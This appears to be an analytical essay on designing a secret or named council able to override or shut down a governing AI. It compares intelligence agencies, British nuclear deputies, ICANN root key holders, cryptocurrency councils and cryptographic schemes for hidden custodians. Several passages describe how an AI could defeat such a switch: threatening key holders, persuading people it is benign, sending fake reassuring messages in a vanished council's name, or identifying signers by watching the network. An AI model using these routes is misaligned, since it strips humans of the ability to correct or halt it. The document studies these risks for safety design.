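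Two exceptions in the Act would be worth copying. Anyone may give an agent's name directly to the intelligence committees of Congress, and agents who identify only themselves commit no offence under it. Peru's secret judges had few safe ways to complain about government pressure, but an override holder with these two rights could tell a committee about a threatening phone call or, as a last resort, give up secrecy and tell a newspaper.

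### A named chief for a hidden staff

British governments did not officially admit that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, existed in peacetime until May 1992, when the prime minister, John Major, acknowledged it in Parliament and named its chief, Sir Colin McColl. Every chief since then has been publicly known, while the rest of the staff stay anonymous. A 1994 law puts the chief in charge of the service's operations and requires the chief to report every year to the prime minister and the foreign secretary.

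Naming one person carries fairly little risk, because the state can guard a single chief much better than thousands of officers. Naming the chief also gives Parliament someone to question. In 2013 the heads of Britain's three main intelligence agencies, including MI6, gave evidence in public for the first time, to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of nine parliamentarians.

That committee can read secret documents, but ministers can withhold some of them and the prime minister can have passages cut from its reports. A senior judge leads inspectors who check how the agencies use their surveillance powers, and a special tribunal hears complaints from the public. In the United States, committees in both houses of Congress oversee the CIA, the agency has its own inspector general, and a secret court rules on requests for some kinds of surveillance.

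A named chair would find it harder to answer for a secret override council. The chief of MI6 can reasonably take the blame for an officer's conduct because the chief can give that officer orders, but the members of a council of nine are supposed to decide independently. If the chair could tell them how to vote, an attacker would need to capture only the chair instead of five members, and the quorum would offer no protection. But a chair who couldn't give orders would be taking the blame for other people's decisions.

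The chair could still fairly answer for everything except the vote. A parliament could ask the chair whether all nine members had passed their financial checks, whether they had turned up to test their keys, and whether anyone had reported a threat. The chair could answer these questions without being a tenth member with a key and a vote, although an attacker might still threaten the chair to learn the members' names.

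### The hidden officers in the el-Masri case

On December 31, 2003, Macedonian border officials took Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, off a bus because his name resembled that of a suspected terrorist. They held him in a hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan. It held him there for four months, although it had established well before his release that it had the wrong man. In May 2004 it left him on a road in Albania.

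The case became public because el-Masri told a lawyer what had happened. German prosecutors investigated, tests on his hair supported his account, and *The New York Times* reported it in January 2005. The CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had no adequate reason to seize him and that his long detention was unjustified. The inspector general's report stayed secret until 2016.

The secret prison probably did more than the officers' hidden names to prolong el-Masri's detention, since no lawyer or judge could reach him there. The hidden names mattered more afterwards, because when a Munich court issued arrest warrants in 2007 for thirteen people suspected of taking part, many of the names were aliases. An American court had already dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it could expose state secrets. According to the Senate's 2014 report on CIA detention, the agency's director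 decided not to punish the officer who had pushed for el-Masri's capture.

The inspector general could question the people involved and had concluded that they were wrong, but could not penalize them. In Bovens's terms, the forum lacked only the power to impose consequences. A committee overseeing a secret override council would therefore need the power to remove a member itself, without asking the government to do it.

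### When the list gets out

Aldrich Ames worked in CIA counterintelligence, where his job was to protect the agency's Soviet operations from spies. In 1985 he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union, and that June he identified at least ten of the most important Soviet citizens working for the CIA and the FBI. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the people he betrayed. Ames was paid or promised about $2.5 million. He paid cash for a $540,000 house and passed two lie detector tests before the FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after he started.

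Ames later said he had betrayed some of the sources partly because they might have learned about him and warned the CIA. A corrupt keeper of an override roster could have the same motive, since the keeper's greatest threat would be an honest member who noticed something wrong.

In February 2022 someone working for Britain's Ministry of Defence accidentally leaked the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain because of their links with British forces. The details were in an emailed spreadsheet that was supposed to contain about 150 rows. The spreadsheet also identified more than 100 British people, including special forces soldiers and MI6 officers, some of whom had vouched for applicants.

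The ministry found out only in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook. A court then banned the press from reporting the leak or the ban, and the public did not learn of the leak until July 2025. The Intelligence and Security Committee complained that nobody had told it either. By July 2025 the government had spent about £400 million on a secret scheme to bring some of the Afghans to Britain. A government review concluded that being on the spreadsheet was unlikely, by itself, to make someone a target, partly because the Taliban already had other records.

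The British spies' names were in the spreadsheet because they had helped with somebody else's paperwork, not because it was a list of spies. Securing the official roster of override holders would therefore not be enough, since the same nine names might appear in tax records, security clearances and the guards' work schedules. A single leak of all nine would also undo most of the improvement secrecy makes to the odds of resisting capture.

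The damage from a leak would be easier to limit with nine people than with 19,000, because a government that knew about the leak could replace the whole council within days. In the Afghan case, the government didn't find out for 18 months.

### Britain's nuclear deputies

The closest existing parallel to a secret override holder may be a British nuclear deputy, someone the prime minister chooses to decide on nuclear retaliation if the prime minister is dead. The government says very little about these deputies. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked Margaret Thatcher in February 1984 who could authorise the firing of nuclear weapons if she were incapacitated. She replied that disclosing this would not be in the interests of national security. Another MP, Tam Dalyell, asked who would decide if every member of the government had been killed, and the recorded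 answer was that successive governments had not discussed such arrangements.

Official statements since then have not mentioned the deputies. In Hansard (2003), Tony Blair says that only the prime minister may order the use of the weapons. A defence minister, Luke Pollard, told the House of Commons the same in February 2026, according to Westminster Brief.

Most of the detail comes from former officials, historians and old files. Gower, a retired admiral who once managed policy on Britain's nuclear command system, limits himself to public information in *United Kingdom* (2019). He says that in a crisis the prime minister "may" nominate deputies, who can decide once the prime minister has died, but he doesn't say how many. The historian Peter Hennessy told the House of Lords there are "usually two", in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Force* (2013).

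Sources differ on when the prime minister appoints nuclear deputies. According to The Irish Times' *Theresa May to be briefed on protocol for firing nuclear weapons*, a new prime minister must appoint two on taking office. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a blog post that quotes declassified files, describes a formal appointment "during a period of rising tension". Both could be true if a prime minister chooses the deputies early and confirms them in a crisis.

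Those files also describe a wider role for the deputies than Gower does. The idea dates from about 1961, when a prime minister visiting Australia might have been a week's journey from home, with no secure line to the American president. A deputy could stand in for a prime minister who was alive but out of reach. By the 1980s the plan was for the First Deputy to wait in Whitehall, London's government district. The Second Deputy would go to the naval headquarters at Northwood, on the edge of the city, and take over if contact with the prime minister and the First Deputy was lost.

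SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, mentions a British "two-man rule" involving the prime minister and a senior deputy. If the senior deputy is also a nuclear deputy, then a nuclear deputy has some part in the process while the prime minister is alive. That seems to conflict with the official position that the prime minister alone decides.

#### Secret from the holder too

If London was destroyed and both deputies were dead, the Cold War plans relied on groups of ministers and officials, code-named PEBBLE, scattered around the country. The senior surviving minister would have taken control of the nuclear submarines. In peacetime the ministers on the PEBBLE list were not told they were on it, according to a briefing for the prime minister that Thin Pinstriped Line quotes.

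People who don't know they have been chosen can't boast about it, sell the information or give themselves away by travelling to a training session. An override council could choose its reserve members without telling them unless the first nine were lost. They would be untrained, which matters more for judging whether an AI has gone wrong than for answering yes or no to a question every minister has thought about. Somebody would also still have to keep a list of their names.

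#### Who the deputies were

The names of a few early deputies are now public. Harold Macmillan, prime minister from 1957 to 1963, wrote down his choices as "First Gravedigger Mr Butler, Second Gravedigger Mr Lloyd", meaning Rab Butler and Selwyn Lloyd, two of his most senior ministers. Harrowell, a blogger, describes Denis Healey, defence secretary later in the 1960s, as another deputy.

These disclosures don't seem to follow a fixed timetable. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry *Defence (Nuclear release procedures)* lists a Downing Street file from 1980 and 1981 as still withheld.

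Attackers wouldn't have to search widely, because the known deputies were all senior ministers. If a prime minister chose two people from a cabinet of 22, a random guess would be right one time in eleven, and a guess that favoured the most senior ministers would probably do better. Colleagues may know more. Jonathan Powell, Tony Blair's chief of staff, recalled ministers "clamouring to be given the task", according to The Irish Times. A minister who had argued for the job and been turned down would have a good idea who got it. Anyone who saw a senior minister move into Northwood during a crisis could also guess that the minister was a deputy.

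But a small, well-known group is easier to hold accountable. Parliament can question every cabinet minister, journalists can examine their finances, and voters can remove them, all without knowing which two are the deputies. Everyone who might hold the secret role therefore has a substantial public record. Colombia's and Peru's anonymous judges had no such record in their secret role. A government could copy the British arrangement by secretly choosing its override holders from a published list of people who already answer to the public for something else.

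### Denis Healey's secret

The public knew Healey was a minister, but not what he would do as a deputy. In 2008 he told a BBC radio programme, *The Human Button*, that he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. Farley (2008) reports that Healey had to hide this during exercises to keep his job. Harrowell describes him in a bunker at High Wycombe, repeatedly pretending to authorise the bombers to take off.

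The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which opposes nuclear weapons, says that Healey would never have authorised their use. His own words may have been less definite. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* quotes him as saying that he would find it "very, very difficult indeed" to agree to use a nuclear weapon. He was also remembering events from about forty years earlier.

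Even so, the exercises apparently didn't reveal his doubts. An override holder might likewise pass every drill while privately believing that nobody should switch off the governing AI. No one would have bribed or threatened this holder, and a check of their finances would find nothing. If five of the nine believed this, the override would fail, and nobody would find out until it was needed.

This matters less for nuclear weapons. As Gower explains, an enemy can't rule out retaliation, whatever the prime minister has decided, so a bluff can still deter an attack. Bluffing might also restrain a governing AI that adjusted its behaviour to avoid being shut down, but it would be useless against one that was going wrong by accident.

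### The letters of last resort

Every new prime minister also writes a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. The letters apply if the prime minister and the deputies are all dead. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026, Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) described writing these letters as one of a new prime minister's least known but most important tasks.

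Each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. The possible instructions are reportedly to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to come under American or Australian command. Only the prime minister knows which instruction the letters contain.

The public therefore knows who wrote the letters but not what they say, as with a cardinal's vote. Forces News reports that the Cabinet Office destroys the letters unread when a new prime minister takes over, so the decision stays secret even after its author leaves office. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, asked the Ministry of Defence whether it planned to release old letters. The ministry replied that it held no relevant documents and that earlier answers suggested nobody had kept the letters. Voters can remove a prime minister but can never judge this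 decision unless the prime minister chooses to talk about it.

The letters also do not unlock anything. Gower says that British submarines have no electronic or physical locks that need a code from outside, and that each one sails with everything its crew needs to fire. The crew's training and obedience keep the weapons from being fired without orders. An override that worked by telling engineers to cut the power would also depend on obedience. The engineers would need a way to verify that the order came from five secret holders, and whoever verified it might learn who the holders were.

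### A power that starts when someone dies

A nuclear deputy usually has nothing to decide, so they are a poor target. Suppose that each year there is a one in a thousand chance that the prime minister is killed and a deputy has to take over. An attacker who bribed the First Deputy would then have about a 1% chance of benefiting from it within ten years. A member of a standing override council might vote every week, and any of those votes could be decisive.

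A deputy is a much better target for an attacker who can also kill the prime minister. If the attacker controlled the deputy, killing the prime minister would give the attacker control of the nuclear decision. Keeping the deputies' names secret makes this harder to plan, which may be the best reason for the secrecy. This reason is weaker for an override council, where killing one member wouldn't transfer that member's power to another.

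Britain's deputies, PEBBLE groups and letters are also designed for a different danger, since they all exist to replace people who have been killed. They don't help if a deputy is alive but too frightened to act, because nobody further down the line takes over from a deputy who refuses. There is no public record of anyone trying to coerce a deputy, so the British case can't show whether secrecy would have protected one.

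A deputy is also easier to remove than an override holder should be. The prime minister picks the deputies and can presumably replace them at any time, which makes sense because they act in the prime minister's place. But override holders might have to shut down an AI that the head of government wants to keep. If the head of government could secretly choose and dismiss override holders, they would be in much the same position as Peru's judges.

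Another safeguard, modelled on the letters, would be a standing instruction that takes effect if the council disappears. For example, engineers could have orders to shut down the governing AI if they heard nothing from the council for a week. Killing the members would then not help someone who wanted to keep the AI running, but anyone who wanted it off would only need to kill them or cut their communications.

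Silence can also be misleading. Under the instructions in the 1980s file, a submarine commander would open the first of two envelopes after four hours without any naval broadcasts, and that envelope explained when to open the prime minister's. Commanders today reportedly use several tests, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. In 2004 a power cut took the station off the air for 15 minutes, and submarines on patrol reportedly went on nuclear alert briefly, according to Forces News. A governing AI that ran the communications network could instead hide a real loss of contact by continuing to send the engineers reassuring messages in the name of a council that no longer existed.

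## Holders of keys to the internet's root and to cryptocurrency funds

Britain will not name the people who might inherit control of its nuclear weapons. But ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, publishes the name and citizenship of every volunteer who helps control the internet's most important digital key. In cryptocurrency, some people who manage other people's money use invented names, and kidnappers have targeted some of those whose names are known.

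### What the root key does

When someone types in a web address, a computer called a resolver asks the domain name system which server to contact. A forged answer could send that person to a fake bank website. Since 2010 the top level of the system, the root zone, has carried digital signatures that let resolvers detect forgeries. The root key signs a second set of keys, which the company Verisign uses to sign the root zone. Every resolver that checks signatures starts by trusting the root key, so someone who misused it could in principle make false records look genuine.

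The root key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, one near each coast of the United States. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a blog post by one of the volunteers, explains that the devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if anyone interferes with them.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the official list from the ICANN-run body that looks after the root zone, names 21 current holders and 12 reserves. Fourteen of the holders are cryptographic officers, seven for each of the two sites with devices that hold the root key. Each officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box inside the site, which contains credentials for switching on the devices. Three of a site's seven officers are needed to switch them on. The other seven holders each keep a smart card somewhere else, such as a bank. These cards hold shares of the key that decrypts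 the root key's backups, so any five of the seven holders could help restore the root key if a disaster wiped the devices.

An attacker would therefore need three officers at one site to help misuse the key, and five to deny that site its quorum. The numbers are reversed for the backups, where restoring the key takes five people and preventing its restoration takes three.

ICANN holds a signing ceremony about four times a year. It usually lasts three or four hours, and anyone can watch it live online. ICANN staff do the signing from a published script while the officers check the seals and serial numbers. The officers later vouch for what they saw, but they never handle the root key.

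Even the PIN for the officers' smart cards is public. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card. The PIN is useless without a card, and the cards are locked in the building.

### Why ICANN publishes the names

ICANN briefly kept the first holders' names secret. In June 2010, a few days before the first ceremony, engineers argued about this on a mailing list. ICANN's Joe Abley said the secrecy was meant "to reduce the chance of pressure or influence" on the volunteers, and that the names would be published afterwards with the audit records. Roy Arends, one of the designers of the signature system, replied that there was no reason to hide the list if it was uncontroversial.

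The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, sided with the critics in its 2010 commentary *the magnificent seven*. It argued that outsiders should have had a chance to vet all seven officers in advance, since three of them could activate the key. Several volunteers had already identified themselves, so the names were no longer entirely secret.

IANA says it involves well-known engineers to improve public confidence in the system. Much of the distrust was about American control of the internet. In the Internet Governance Project's *who do you trust to sign the root* (2010), the engineer Thierry Moreau describes the volunteer scheme as ICANN's answer to that worry, and says no earlier use of cryptography had seemed to need so much transparency. If the volunteers had been anonymous, the public could hardly have been sure that the group was international.

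ICANN still withholds some information. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says IANA will keep everything in a volunteer's application confidential except the name and citizenship. The volunteers undergo background checks every five years. Once a year, each person with a recovery card must prove they still have it, typically by sending a photograph of the card with a secret phrase that IANA supplies. An override council could copy this test, which would at least reveal a member who had lost a key or stopped answering messages.

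### The key change of October 2026

On October 11, 2026, the root zone began using a new root key, for the second time since 2010. ICANN staff had generated the key at a ceremony in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, so that resolvers would have time to add it to their trusted keys. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had done so.

The change went smoothly. ICANN announced four days later that the change had finished as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp addresses. ICANN was still investigating reports that some systems were affected. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two of the problems users reported: mail servers on older software that could no longer look up signed addresses, and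 a router that recognised only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

Nobody was trying to coerce the holders when ICANN replaced the root key, so the replacement did not test whether making their names public is safe. It did confirm that ICANN can replace the key, which limits how long a stolen one would be useful. But 21 months passed between the new key's publication and its use, and an emergency replacement would probably break many more systems.

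### Why the named holders have been safe

No attempt to threaten or bribe a holder of the internet's root keys seems to have become public, although four of the current 21 have served since 2010. This may be because the holders are poor targets.

A kidnapper who took an officer's metal key would still have to open a box inside a guarded building. The *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), by PTI, the ICANN affiliate that operates the root key, says that reaching and activating a device takes at least seven people in four roles: three officers, two people who control the safes, an administrator and a witness.

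PTI says it chose these combinations so that, if 5% of the trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude would be below one in a million. If each of seven volunteer officers independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 1 in 270, so the other roles have to provide the rest of the protection.

PTI's figure is also based on the assumption that dishonesty is spread at random, so it does not cover an attacker who reads the list of names and threatens the people on it one by one.

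A thief would also gain little, because the root key has no money attached to it. To profit from a forged signature, the thief would have to intercept victims' traffic and feed them false records, and would fool only resolvers that trusted the signature. Misuse during a ceremony would happen in front of staff, other officers and an online audience. Engineers would probably soon notice a forged record that reached the whole internet, but perhaps not one that reached only one victim.

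Preventing the use of the root key would achieve little. Each ceremony signs Verisign's keys for a three-month period, so kidnapping five officers at one site would have no immediate effect. The other site has its own seven officers, and IANA's policy requires emergency procedures for when too few volunteers can attend. Because the system can carry on without the officers, there is less reason to coerce them, but they also have no real veto. An override holder must have a real veto, or the people running the governing AI could ignore the council.

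Publishing the names also does not prevent a government from keeping holders out, a risk that worries the volunteer who wrote APNIC's post. Both sites are in the United States, but only three of the 21 holders are American. If that happened, the 18 holders from other countries could complain publicly under their own names, but they could not get to the devices.

### Wonderland's treasury manager

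A thief who gets the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can take the money within minutes, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. Many people who manage such wallets therefore have good reason to hide who they are.

Wonderland was a cryptocurrency investment project whose treasury was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or about $1 billion by some press accounts. Its treasury manager was known only as 0xSifu. On January 27, 2022, an online investigator called ZachXBT revealed that 0xSifu was Michael Patryn, and Wonderland's founder, Daniele Sestagalli, confirmed it.

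Patryn had served a prison sentence in the United States, under the name Omar Dhanani, for his part in trading stolen card and identity data. He had also co-founded QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2019 owing its customers about C$215 million. Investigators blamed the collapse mainly on fraud by his co-founder, Gerald Cotten, and Patryn had left the company years earlier.

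The price of Wonderland's token fell sharply, and its investors voted to remove Patryn. There has been no public finding that he stole from the treasury, but the investors had been denied a fact that most of them evidently thought disqualified him.

Sestagalli said he had known who Patryn was for about a month and had decided that Patryn's past should not determine his future. He kept Patryn's identity secret from the people whose money was at risk. Wonderland's investors already had most of the powers that Bovens requires of a forum, and they used them within days of learning the name.

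The case also shows a weakness in judging secret holders by their record under a pseudonym, because that record leaves out anything they did before adopting it. 0xSifu's record did not include Patryn's convictions. A confidential background check could have found them without publishing his name, but only if the checker had been independent of Sestagalli and willing to act.

### Kidnappings of people known to have cryptocurrency

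On January 21, 2025, kidnappers took David Balland and his partner from their home in central France. Balland was a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a large ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder. Police freed Balland the next day, and a day later they found his partner tied up in the boot of a car.

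Balland had left Ledger in 2021. Like the father of the Colombian judge Marta Lucía González, he was attacked over a connection that no longer gave him any power. The kidnappers did not need a hostage who controlled the money, because they could pressure someone who did. In May 2025 another gang in Paris kidnapped the father of a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Keeping an override holder's role secret would not protect the holder from this method if the attackers seized someone the holder cared about and publicly announced their demands.

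The security firm CertiK counted 72 confirmed physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners worldwide in 2025, about three quarters more than in 2024. The true number is probably higher, since some victims keep quiet. These figures don't measure the risk to a member of a council, because most of the victims were attacked for money that they or their families could hand over without anyone else's consent.

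Some victims had never publicised their wealth. In 2020 a leak from Ledger, which sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, exposed the names and postal addresses of roughly 270,000 customers. As part of its response to the kidnappings, France has let company directors keep their home addresses out of the public business register since August 2025, although their names still appear. In line with Nissenbaum's argument, an address can be more dangerous to reveal than a name. ICANN similarly publishes a key holder's name but not the rest of the application.

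### Arbitrum's elected emergency council

Arbitrum is a network that handles transactions for Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Changing its software normally requires a vote by the owners of its token, followed by a delay. In an emergency, nine members of its twelve-member Security Council can change the software without the vote or the delay. An attacker would therefore need control of nine members to make an emergency change, but only four to block one.

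The token owners elect the council's members, and those who own more tokens get more votes. Candidates campaign publicly, and the foundation that supports the network checks them before the final round. No more than three members may come from the same organisation, which makes it harder for one employer to control the council.

In April 2026, thieves stole about $290 million from Kelp DAO, another cryptocurrency project, and moved some of it onto Arbitrum. The council took 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from the thieves and put it in a wallet that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governing bodies could unlock.

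The freeze is one of the closest existing parallels to using an override. A few known people interrupted an automated system within days, against the wishes of somebody with a great deal to lose. Because the action was public, token owners could see what the council had done and vote out members who had abused their power, but the thieves could look up the same twelve names. The freeze may also have made the members more attractive targets, because it proved that nine of them could move someone else's money.

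### When publicity is dangerous

The danger to a named holder depends heavily on what an attacker gets by capturing that one person.

| | Root key officer | Sole owner of a cryptocurrency wallet | Arbitrum council member |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one captive provides | A key to a box in a guarded building | All the money | One of the nine approvals needed |
| Time needed for misuse | Days, with staff present | Minutes | Possibly hours, once nine agree |
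| Who would notice | Staff, other officers and online viewers | Perhaps nobody until the money is gone | Anyone watching the blockchain |
| Can others undo it? | Largely, though replacing the key is slow | Rarely | Often, unless the money has left the network |

An override council whose members are publicly known could adopt most of ICANN's protections. Members' keys could be made to work only inside a guarded building, with staff and other members present, so a key stolen from someone's home would be useless. Trained reserves could replace a missing member.

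These protections work better against misuse than against obstruction. If five of nine members were too frightened to act, there would be no forged signature or missing money for anyone to notice.

ICANN's protections are also slow. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says an emergency ceremony is expected 48 to 72 hours after the announcement, which could be far too late to stop a governing AI that was doing serious harm.

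A council could avoid some of this delay by having two quorums. Any three of the nine members might be able to pause the AI for 72 hours from wherever they were, while a longer shutdown would take five members meeting in the guarded building. An attacker would then have to capture seven members to prevent a pause, instead of five. But three corrupt members could pause the AI on their own, so the law would have to stop them from ordering another pause as soon as the first ended.

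## Cryptographic designs that hide holders but can still identify them

A council with secret members usually has to trust someone with its roster. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. Some schemes let a council prove that five of its members agreed without revealing which five, and a few also let a court identify them later.

### A kill switch with anonymous custodians

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the closest thing to a design for a secret override council. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) The proposal uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, and a technique for hiding a program's contents while it runs. Developers would train and run the AI entirely on encrypted data, so it could not read or write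 unencrypted messages without a key.

One design would split the key for communicating with the AI into shards and distribute them secretly to custodians. A quorum of custodians would be needed to send the AI a question or read its answer. If the AI misbehaved, custodians would destroy their shards. With a quorum of five out of nine, destroying five shards would leave only four, and the AI would be cut off permanently. Killing five custodians could have the same effect.

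One commenter objected that a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job, and that the switch "was never the weak part". The AI could convince everyone that it was benevolent until they let it run the world, or it could threaten enough of the key holders, along with the electricity company and the owner of the server room. Another commenter pointed out that the custodians must read the decrypted output to notice trouble, which makes people the weakest part of the system.

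The proposer agreed about the weakest link and called the scheme a marginal improvement on a physical switch. But the proposer replied that to threaten the custodians, the AI would have to know who they were and either escape the encryption or manipulate people covertly. Using a physical switch would expose the custodians.

That reply is reasonable as long as the names stay secret, but the proposal does not explain who the custodians should be or how to hand out the shards without somebody learning who received them. The proposer admits that the encryption would need enormous computing power and that passing every question and answer through a quorum would be a bottleneck. Nine people could not handle every question and answer for an AI that decided thousands of tax cases a day.

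The kill switches now on sale are much simpler. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single AI agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agents need. The article doesn't mention a quorum or hidden custodians.

### Splitting a key

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a secret. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and works out 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 10, 13 and 16. The dealer keeps only the remainders after dividing by 11, so the shares are 10, 2 and 5.

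Custodians 1 and 2 can find the slope by subtracting custodian 1's share from custodian 2's, which gives 2 − 10 = −8. This is equivalent to 3 because adding 11 makes no difference in this arithmetic. Going back one step from custodian 1's share gives 10 − 3 = 7.

Custodian 2 alone learns nothing about the secret. Each of the eleven possible secrets, from 0 to 10, fits a share of 2 with exactly one slope, so the share doesn't rule any of them out. More computing power doesn't help, even if the attacker is a very capable AI.

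For larger quorums the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, 2020) explains that a quorum of k needs a random polynomial of degree k − 1 with the secret as its constant term. If the quorum is five out of nine, any five shares are enough to recover the secret, while four reveal nothing about it. ICANN splits the key to its backups in a similar way, though among volunteers whose names are public.

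An attacker with ten years could steal the shares one at a time. The custodians can prevent this by changing the shares regularly without changing the secret. In the example, they could add a random line through zero, such as 5x, which turns the shares into 4, 1 and 9. Any two of these still give 7, but an attacker with custodian 1's old share (10) and custodian 2's new one (1) would get 8.

In the basic method, the dealer knows the secret and who received each share. Holders can avoid needing a dealer by generating the shares together, and they can use their shares to sign an order without ever assembling the key, but neither improvement hides who they are.

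### A lottery that only the winners can see

A council could avoid keeping a list of members by letting them select themselves in secret. *Algorand*, by Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, describes a cryptocurrency that does this. For each step of its work, every user's computer combines the user's secret key with a public number to produce an unpredictable result. A good enough result wins the user a seat on the committee. Nobody else can calculate the result in advance, but the winner can prove it afterwards.

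An attacker therefore doesn't know whom to target until a selected member sends a message with proof of selection attached. By then it's too late, because each member sends only one message and the next step has a new committee. According to its specification, Algorand also has users delete their one-use signing keys after each message, so capturing the users later won't help an attacker rewrite the record. Gilad and colleagues simulated up to 500,000 users, and the system confirmed transactions in under a minute.

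An override council could hold a similar lottery among 200 named people. If each had a 4.5% chance of winning, the lottery would seat nine people on average. But about one draw in twenty would seat too few for a quorum of five, so a real council would need a larger committee. The public number would also need protection. Benhamouda and colleagues warn that an attacker who can influence it may try many values until the people they want win.

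The lottery protects the system better than it protects the people. An attacker gains nothing by attacking a machine that has already sent its only message, but can still take revenge on a person who has signed an order to shut down a governing AI. The attacker could also announce beforehand that anyone who signs will suffer for it, which would threaten all 200 people even if the attacker didn't know who had won.

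Secret selection also hides neglect, because a winner who does nothing looks the same as a loser. The law could require all 200 to publish their results a month later. A winner couldn't fake a loss, since each pair of key and public number has only one valid result. But this would expose everyone on the committee, including those who had voted honestly to leave a dangerous person's favourite AI switched off.

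### Passing a secret to unknown successors

Members of Algorand's committees need only their own keys, so they have nothing to pass on. If the override depends on a split key, each committee must give its shares to successors without learning who they are. Benhamouda and colleagues do this with the help of a separate committee of nominators:

1. A private lottery picks the nominators.
2. Each nominator secretly chooses one person at random and creates a pair of one-time keys. The nominator publishes one key, which locks messages, and an encrypted copy of the other, which unlocks them. Only the chosen person can decrypt that copy, and nothing on it shows who that is.
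3. Everyone in the pool tries to decrypt every copy. Anyone who succeeds has a seat on the next committee.
4. Each current holder splits their share into smaller shares, locks one with each published key, and erases the original. The holder then posts the locked pieces with a proof that they are correct.
5. The new holders unlock their pieces and combine them into new shares of the same secret.

The outgoing holders never learn who replaced them, but each nominator knows the name of one new holder, and a corrupt nominator can choose a corrupt friend. A seat is safe only if both the nominator and the nominee are honest. If a fraction f of the pool is corrupt, about (1 − f)² of the seats are safe. That is 64% of the seats when 20% of the pool is corrupt, but only 49% when 30% is. The committee loses its honest majority when the corrupt fraction reaches 1 − √0.5, or about 29%.

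The scheme also depends on holders erasing their old shares. Because the secret stays the same, anyone who later bought a quorum of shares from a single past committee could reconstruct it.

*YOSO*, by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, developed this approach into a general model called "You Only Speak Once", in which a machine stays hidden until it sends its only message. *SCALES*, which proposes a less demanding alternative, describes such computations as too resource-intensive to be practical. An override used once a week might be practical, since it would need far less computation.

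The harder problem is that committee members can't talk to each other, because a message would expose its sender to recipients who might be corrupt. Machines can follow a fixed procedure without discussion, but nine people would each have to judge alone whether a governing AI had gone wrong.

### Five signatures and no names

In both the lottery and the handover, members reveal themselves when they act. A threshold ring signature can keep them hidden even then. It proves that at least k people on a published list signed a message, but doesn't show which ones. Bresson, Stern and Szydlo introduced the idea in 2002.

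In *Count Me In!*, Aranha, Hall-Andersen and colleagues build such signatures out of mathematical puzzles. For a council of nine with a quorum of five, the signature would contain nine proofs, one for each member. Each proof shows that somebody knew either that member's secret key or the answer to a puzzle, without showing which. The puzzles are linked so that at least five of them have answers nobody can know. At least five of the proofs must therefore have come from real keys.

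Members can sign separately, so they don't have to identify themselves to each other. Someone can also add a signature to a statement others have already signed. But an override council would need to collect the signatures privately, because publishing the first one would warn the AI that a shutdown might be coming.

Signers on a small council are hard to hide. *Obscura-PQ* (2026), a design for private payments, states the limit for a single signer. If t of the r possible signers are corrupt, an attacker can guess the honest signer with a probability of 1/(r − t). A group of signers can be easier to identify. If four of nine members work for the attacker and none of them signed, a valid signature from five members must have come from the other five.

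Adding 191 names to the list would hide the signers better, but any five of the 200 people could then use the override. The council could instead add fake members whose keys nobody held, but the official who created those keys might secretly keep five of them.

Ring signatures have no manager who can reveal the signers, so an attacker cannot get the names by threatening one. Bresson and colleagues point out that having no manager makes unconditional anonymity possible, meaning that even unlimited computing power could not identify the signers from the signature. A governing AI might still find the signers by watching the network. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* notes that a machine stops being anonymous as soon as it sends a message.

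The same anonymity protects corrupt holders. If a foreign state bribed five members to shut down a useful AI, no court could identify them from the signature. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025), a survey of private payment methods, describes traceable ring signatures, a partial remedy that exposes a signer only in special circumstances, such as spending the same money twice. A council could use them to catch a member who signed both for and against a shutdown, but not one who took a bribe and signed only once.

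### Signatures that a tracer can open

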